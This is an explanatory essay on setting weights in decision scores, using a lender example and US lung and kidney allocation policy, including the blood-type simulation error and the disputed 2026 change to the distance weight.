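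They add that models estimate claims with error, and that many organisations may repeat the same error. If three banks use the same score and a threshold of 0.76, all of them refuse an applicant at 0.72. If each bank instead independently approved 64 per cent of such applicants at random, all three would refuse only about 5 per cent. Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They consider it unfair for an arbitrary choice of model to decide a person's outcome when equally accurate models disagree, so they try to make the predictions agree or withhold them.

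Broome's argument works better for kidneys than for this loan. Nearly everyone on a transplant list would benefit from a kidney, so a chance of one is worth having. If b is 15, the applicant at 0.72 loses 0.6 from the loan on average, so a lottery would give them a chance at something that, on average, would harm them.

### Sending disputed cases to a person

Instead of using a lottery, the lender could automatically approve or refuse applicants for whom the decision is the same at every b from 5 to 15, and send the other 160 of its 1,000 applicants to a loan officer. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes a similar system for cases where judgements conflict. High-risk cases go to a person, others may need more information, and low-risk cases remain automatic if human review is expensive.

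A case is worth referring for review only if the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs 0.5 and reveals the applicant's own b, which was equally likely to be 5 or 15. Only the 53 applicants with repayment chances between about 0.67 and 0.72 are then worth referring. If the officer judges b correctly only 80 per cent of the time, a review is worth at most 0.45, so none of them are worth referring.

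Evidence on human judgement is mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. A judge may release a high-risk defendant because they accept more risk than the algorithm's designers did, which is a disagreement about values and not a mistaken prediction.

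In child protection, *Better Together?* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial with 4,681 children, in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score but were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent without an increase in investigations. The gains were largest in complex cases, including those where the workers had expressed uncertainty. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. The paper instead estimates that workers with the score would probably do better than the score alone. In college advising, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive but not confirmatory evidence that advisers' discretion helps students.

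None of these studies referred cases to people because the answer depended on a disputed value, so they support giving discretion to well-informed staff more than they support this kind of referral. An officer can improve on a general estimate of b by asking an applicant about savings, but has no similar way to discover λ. If one officer thinks λ is 0.5 and another thinks it is 2, applicants with a 60 per cent chance of repaying and a b of 5 will get a loan only if they see the second officer, which makes this an unacknowledged lottery too.

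Replacing the officer with a language model would not solve this. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models that rarely defer may push users towards firm answers where people would hesitate, and recommend recording deferrals so that others can review them. A lender could also record its officers' decisions for review, which would reveal any consistent differences between officers.

### Pilots, review dates and new surveys

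A lender can also approve a small number of disputed loans to learn how much harm defaults cause. If it lends to 50 applicants with a 0.72 probability of repayment, about 14 will default. Choosing at random which applicants in the disputed range get loans would help it separate the effects of the loan from those of the borrowers' circumstances. The lender can reverse the policy afterwards, but that won't restore the homes some borrowers have lost. If b is 15, the pilot does a net 50 units of harm. If b is 5, refusing everyone while waiting for better evidence would forgo 90 units of benefit from those 50 loans.

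Amsterdam's trial of its welfare fraud model shows that a pilot can lead an organisation to drop a model. The city had projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The project manager told reporters for the Pulitzer Center investigation that the city meant to find out whether the model worked, not to continue regardless. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the outside adviser who recommended stopping argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The alderman wanted certainty that discrimination would be prevented, a standard that no pilot could have met and that the city's caseworkers didn't meet either. Before running a pilot, a lender should decide how it will act on a result the pilot could produce, such as refusing applicants at 0.72 if the estimate of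 b is above 11.4.

The review date should depend on when the harm appears. A review after one year would miss the harm that bad credit causes in later years. Amsterdam's experience can't show whether regular reviews improve a rule, because the city ended the project after evaluating a single pilot.

New surveys carry the opposite risk, that a lender will react to changes that aren't real. Answers in the repeated kidney surveys often changed without any lasting change of view, so a lender that reset its threshold after every survey would partly be responding to noise. Combining the results of several rounds reduces the noise but also delays the response to real changes in borrowers' circumstances. A change in bankruptcy law would justify measuring b again before the next review, but not reopening the choice of λ.

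## How the United States sets the weights for allocating donated lungs and kidneys

The United States ranks patients for donated lungs with a weighted score similar to the one used by the imaginary lender in the running example. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donated organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer gives each compatible patient a composite allocation score and lists the patients from highest to lowest. The organisation that recovered the lungs should offer them in that order.

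Before March 2023, the network sorted lung patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as a distance of 250 nautical miles between the donor and the patient's hospital, and compared patients only within a class. The composite score replaced these boundaries with points, an approach the network calls continuous distribution. The network has been trying to do the same for kidneys since 2020.

### What a point is worth

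The score combines attributes, rating scales and weights. An attribute is a fact about the patient that affects the score, such as age or distance from the donor. A rating scale converts the attribute into a number from 0 to 1, and a weight sets how many points a rating of 1 earns. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights for lungs before and after a disputed change that took effect in May 2026.

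| Attribute | Points from 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Difficulty of matching (blood type, antibodies and height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

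The weights imply rates of exchange between patients. Under the 2023 score, each expected year of life after the transplant earned 5 points, up to five years. Being under 18 therefore counted as much as four extra years of survival, and having once donated an organ counted as much as one. (The five-year limit raises the same problem for younger patients as the horizon of the UK liver score.)

Urgency and survival after the transplant have equal weights, but their rating scales differ so much that the equality means little. If d is the number of days a patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant, the 2023 score awarded

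25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

points for urgency. A patient with half a year to live got 4.2 points, and one with about five weeks got 17.8. When someone has only days left, losing one more expected day on the waiting list adds as many points as 17 extra days of life after the transplant. For someone almost certain to live out the year, it adds as many as two thirds of a day. Under the score that the network used from 2005 to 2023, the figure was two days for everyone.

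*A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) lists this steepness as a shortcoming of the newer score because it can favour patients who are too ill to benefit. The paper also reports that short-term survival after transplant was similar before and after the change in the network's two-year monitoring, so the feared harm had not clearly appeared.

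Most patients are far from the steep end of the urgency scale. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,803 adults waiting for lungs between March and September 2023. Half could expect to live at least 329 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which earned them less than 0.4 of the 25 urgency points. The weights alone are therefore a very poor guide to what decides between two typical patients.

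### The 2022 kidney exercise

Each organ has its own committee, and the committees have held different values. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the liver score puts the most urgent patients first, while one of the kidney scores favours those likely to live longest after a transplant. The planned kidney score would combine such aims openly. Healio's *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021) shows it as a weighted sum of ten attributes, with the weights not yet filled in.

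To help set the weights, the network consulted the transplant community. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part between 27 January and 23 March 2022. They compared eight kinds of patient in 28 pairs, using the 1-to-9 scale of the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

| Group | Share of participants | Share of influence if groups count equally |
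|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 17% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 17% |
| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| Staff of organisations that recover organs | 8% | 17% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% | 17% |
| General public and others | 1% | 17% |

Most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, so few people still waiting for a first kidney could have taken part as patients. Those still waiting have the most at stake and know best what another year of dialysis is like.

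The majority preferences formed a single order. Medically urgent patients, who can no longer have dialysis, won all seven of their comparisons. Patients who are extremely hard to match came next, followed by children and prior living donors, with opinion split between those two groups. The next places went to patients with a long expected survival, those who had waited 10 to 15 years, and those whose kidneys had failed after a liver transplant. Patients near the donor lost every comparison.

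The weights differed between groups. Opinions also varied within each group, and Larkin says this is why many comparisons ended in a moderate preference or a balance. Some of these balances may therefore hide strong disagreement.

Because hospital professionals dominated the overall result, Larkin also calculated a version in which all six groups counted equally. Four of the six groups are professionals, so equal weighting only reduces their combined influence from about 90 per cent to 67 per cent. It also gives the public group, which had about four members, as much influence as some 280 hospital professionals. Each member of the public group then counts roughly 65 times as much as a surgeon or transplant nurse, so one unusual answer could visibly change the result.

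The wording of the questions also changed four days after the exercise opened, when the organisers amended the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the alternative was a patient very far away, whose kidney would need a very long flight. Before then, participants could not know how much travel they were being asked to weigh against urgency or waiting time, and they may have imagined a shorter journey.

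The weights could not capture some of the views in participants' comments. Several participants wanted distance to count more for kidneys at high risk of failing, which do worse after long storage. A fixed set of weights can't express this, so the kidney committee added donor modifiers, which change some weights according to the kidney on offer. One participant objected to choosing between a child and a patient with a long expected survival, since a child is usually both. Another didn't want medical urgency to count at all, because hospitals could manipulate it.

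The exercise was only advisory. The committee gave its own ratings, and the report included a reminder that the community results were not a public opinion survey and that committee members should read the comments alongside the numbers. The committee then decided which weights to test.

### From weights to results

*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) reports that the committee drew up initial weights from the community's answers and had them simulated in spring 2022. After it began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the committee started from the results it wanted rather than from how important each attribute was. For example, patients with blood types O and B should not lose access, and kidneys, especially high-risk ones, should travel less far. The MIT researchers looked for weights that best balanced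 these aims and showed the committee how results changed as an attribute gained or lost priority.

This avoids a weakness of the 2022 exercise, because committee members can judge a fall in transplants for type O patients more easily than whether one attribute is five times as important as another. But many of the committee's aims were to keep things as they were, such as giving medically urgent patients and those who had already received another organ a priority similar to the one they had under existing policy. Until September 2023, the project's main goal was to move to a points system with minimal disruption. The community's ranking could therefore influence the weights only to the extent that the results stayed close to the old ones.

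Slow simulations limited how many weights the committee could try. Wood, Lyden and colleagues report in *Match-Run Analysis for Designing and Evaluating Allocation Policies* that the committee requested one round of simulations on 28 March 2023 and received the results on 11 July. At three and a half months a round, a committee comparing weights of 10, 12 and 15 per cent has to request all three at once or wait most of a year. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the analytical tools behind allocation policy had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. Their co-authors include MIT researchers and Larkin and Temple, who wrote the network's two kidney reports. Faster tools change who can take part in the choice, because members can ask about a weight in a meeting and see its consequences before they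 vote.

### Why the kidney work stopped

By September 2023, three years after it started, the committee was preparing to finalise the score, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2024). That month the network's board gave it new goals, which were to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused, reduce allocation out of sequence, and consider a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys.

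Allocation out of sequence means that an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list. An organisation might skip patients because hospitals keep refusing a kidney that is deteriorating, or because a nearby hospital is easier to deal with. The existing simulator could not predict which kidneys would go unused, so the national transplant registry tested nine ways of adding that prediction. The best one slightly underestimated the number of unused kidneys. None could reliably simulate how long a kidney stays on ice, and that time is one of the main reasons distance is a concern.

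In 2025, HRSA reviewed out-of-sequence allocation and told the network to pause its continuous distribution work until it had fixed the problem. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the review found a need for greater consistency, transparency and compliance safeguards. A good argument for fixing this first is that if organisations often depart from the list, the weights no longer determine who gets a kidney, and the patients they skip have no way of knowing why. But the pause left kidneys under the older system of classes, whose hard boundaries the project was meant to remove.

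### The lung score and its blood-type error

Lungs had moved to the new system on 9 March 2023. The lung committee had also worked with the MIT researchers, and took its values for distance and children's priority from points the researchers' analysis had identified as critical. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that in simulations before the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent, depending on the scenario.

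The simulations used to develop the policy had also predicted more transplants for patients with blood type O, but in the first three months transplants to these patients fell from 308 to 276, while every other blood type gained. Lyden and colleagues explain that the simulation mistakenly allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, when they can accept only type O lungs. Patients with other blood types can often take type O lungs too, so type O patients face more competition for a smaller supply.

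On 27 September 2023, the network raised the points for blood type O from 0.455 to 5, for B from 0.24 to 2.24, and for A from 0.05 to 0.30. Type AB patients, who can take lungs from any donor, stayed at 0. After adjusting for differences between patients, Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O rose by 29 per cent, but was still only 52 per cent of the rate for type A patients before the change, up from 40 per cent.

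They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients, with 48 or 49 fewer for type A and 9 or 10 fewer for type B. The fairer score would have left the number of people who died waiting at around 105, with about five fewer deaths among type O patients and about four more among type A.

This was an estimation error, and the network corrected it within seven months because it could compare a prediction with a count. The early record of the score is otherwise good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, finds that transplant rates rose, waiting-list deaths fell and short-term survival after transplants did not decline. It also notes better access for women and short patients, but lists continuing disadvantages for type O patients, longer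 journeys for donated lungs and more allocation out of sequence. US hospitals performed a record 3,404 lung transplants in 2024, according to OPTN/SRTR data.

### The vote of November 2025

In October 2025, HRSA reported a rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation that correlated with the introduction of the 2023 score. The lung committee had been planning further help for type O patients, but the board asked it to look first for ways to simplify lung allocation and improve compliance, since out-of-sequence offers could stop any new blood-type points from working as intended.

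On 20 November, the board used an emergency procedure to adopt one of the options the committee had reviewed. It raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent, cut every other weight by a little under 6 per cent, and introduced a new rating scale for distance. The changes took effect on 7 May 2026. The board said it wanted to shorten the median journey and reduce the number of different hospitals near the top of each list, so that organisations would have less reason to skip patients. The network accepts that the changes won't eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

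If organisations were skipping distant patients to reach nearby ones, moving nearby patients up the list should improve compliance almost by definition, because the list would then be closer to what the organisations were already doing. The change is useful if long journeys were causing delays and wasted lungs, but much less useful if organisations were skipping patients merely for convenience. In that case, the new weights would turn a habit into a policy, as an automated lending rule would if it copied loan officers' past decisions.

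### How the order of patients changes

Suppose candidate A has 40 points from everything except distance and a distance rating of 0.2, while candidate B has 34 points and a rating of 0.7. If the rating scales stay fixed, A leads by 42 to 41 when distance has a weight of 10. At a weight of 15, the other points shrink to 85/90 of their former value, and B leads by 42.6 to 40.8. The lead changes at a weight of about 11.8, so people who disagree about whether distance should count for 12 or 15 per cent would still both choose B.

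The order of two patients at the same hospital never changes, because they are equally far from the donor and all their other points shrink in proportion, so the dispute is only about patients at different distances from the donor.

The board also replaced the scale, which made the change much bigger than the new weight alone would have made it. The next table applies the published formulas to four distances. Its middle column shows the results if the board had changed only the weight.

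| Distance (nautical miles) | Points before | Weight of 15, old scale | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |
| 2,000 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 2.85 |

Under the old rules, a patient 100 miles from the donor had a 1.7-point advantage over a patient 1,000 miles away. Changing the weight alone would have raised this to 2.5 points, but with the new scale as well it is 9.5. The advantage used to be equivalent to about four months of expected survival after a transplant and is now equivalent to two years.

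Suppose A's hospital is 1,000 miles from the donor and B's is 100 miles away, and they have the same 40 and 34 points for everything else. A would have led by 47.2 to 42.8 under the old rules, and by 48.5 to 45.4 if only the weight had changed, from 10 to 15 per cent. Under the rules now in force, which also changed the scale, B leads by 45.3 to 41.5. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the weight would therefore have missed that B overtakes A.

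Most of the drop comes between 400 and 1,000 miles, where a patient loses 9 points. This comes close to restoring the kind of sharp geographical boundary that continuous distribution was supposed to remove.

### The objections

In a letter to HRSA and the network, supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) said that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The network's published explanation mentions that the committee reviewed several options, but not that it opposed the change. The foundation argued that statistical modelling had shown more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hardest to match. It also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself, and that nobody had enough data to tell whether it was clinically significant.

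This is partly a dispute about facts, such as whether the change increases deaths and whether the number of out-of-sequence lungs would have fallen anyway. But someone who accepted all the committee's forecasts could still think that a faster and more predictable system was worth some loss of access for distant patients. Participants in the 2022 kidney exercise ranked distance last, but this is only weak evidence about what people think of that trade-off, because kidneys survive much longer outside the body than lungs do.

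Fourteen leaders of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington State made a wider case against the change in June 2026, in a comment on OPTN's consultation page, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They argued that the change conflicts with the Final Rule, the federal regulation on organ allocation, and that better organ preservation is already making distance less of an obstacle. They asked the network to revoke the change and to subject any future one to full modelling and public comment. Their hospitals stand to lose lungs, so they have a reason to object as well as direct knowledge of the effects. The network also relies on the Final Rule, which requires allocation policies to include procedures that promote compliance.

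Individual patients and relatives objected too. A woman in Iowa who received two lungs in 1999, at a hospital at least four hours' drive away, feared longer waits for people who live far from a major centre. A relative of a man who had a high-risk double transplant in 2024 wrote that the man would not have survived under the new weights. Parts of the two comments are identical, including a list of complaints about the process, so counting comments would exaggerate how many people reached those views independently.

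Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions but wrote in a personal capacity, criticised the change at first and later partly reversed his position. He now thinks that giving distance more weight could weaken the incentive for hospitals to list patients only when they are extremely ill. Deaths might rise at first, he argues, but more people might receive lungs at a better stage of their illness and live longer. He also suggests that discussion can lead an expert committee to a poor decision, so its unanimity shouldn't settle the matter. His argument about incentives is plausible but untested. The new weights don't change the order of patients at any one hospital, so any effect would have to come from competition between hospitals at different distances.

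### How many patients move

The best available estimate of the effects comes from a study in *CHEST*, which Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) summarises. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University used registry data on 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres to estimate how many compatible donors were available to each candidate, giving distant donors less weight, as the score does.

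Even before the change, centres in the West had about 30 per cent lower donor availability than those in the Midwest. Under the new rules, availability falls in every region and the geographical gaps widen. The California and Washington programme leaders, citing the same study, say that the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed centres more than doubles. Availability falls everywhere because the measure discounts distant donors more steeply than before. The number of donated lungs is the same, so the fall doesn't mean fewer transplants. The widening gap matters more, because it shows who loses relative to others.

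The researchers also re-ranked candidates under both sets of rules. Of the candidates in the top ten under the old rules, who were the most likely to get an offer, 23.9 per cent dropped out of the top ten under the new ones. Type O patients and others who are hard to match moved down more than most, which works against the 2023 correction. Type O candidates in the West are at a disadvantage both because few donors are compatible and because many of those donors are far away.

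Cleveland Clinic concludes that the sickest patients may not be the first to get offers, depending on where they are. The 23.9 per cent figure alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show how ill the displaced patients were compared with those who replaced them. It also doesn't predict how many patients will die. Finding that out requires simulating or observing what happens after the ranking, including which offers hospitals refuse. Shin and colleagues published a new lung simulator in November 2026 that could help, but they built it around 2017 to 2019, before the composite score existed.

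The network plans to do its own monitoring, with monthly figures and a detailed report every three months. It will compare deaths, transplants and out-of-sequence allocation across five periods. One of them runs from August 2025 to May 2026, when the network was already paying more attention to the problem. Any fall in out-of-sequence allocation during those months would not be due to the new weights. The plan doesn't specify what result would lead the board to reverse the change.

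According to HRSA (2026), the public could comment until 3 July, eight weeks after the new weights took effect. It is unclear what the board has decided since. Under the emergency resolution, the change expires 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first. If that period runs from the day the new weights came into force, it ends in May 2027.
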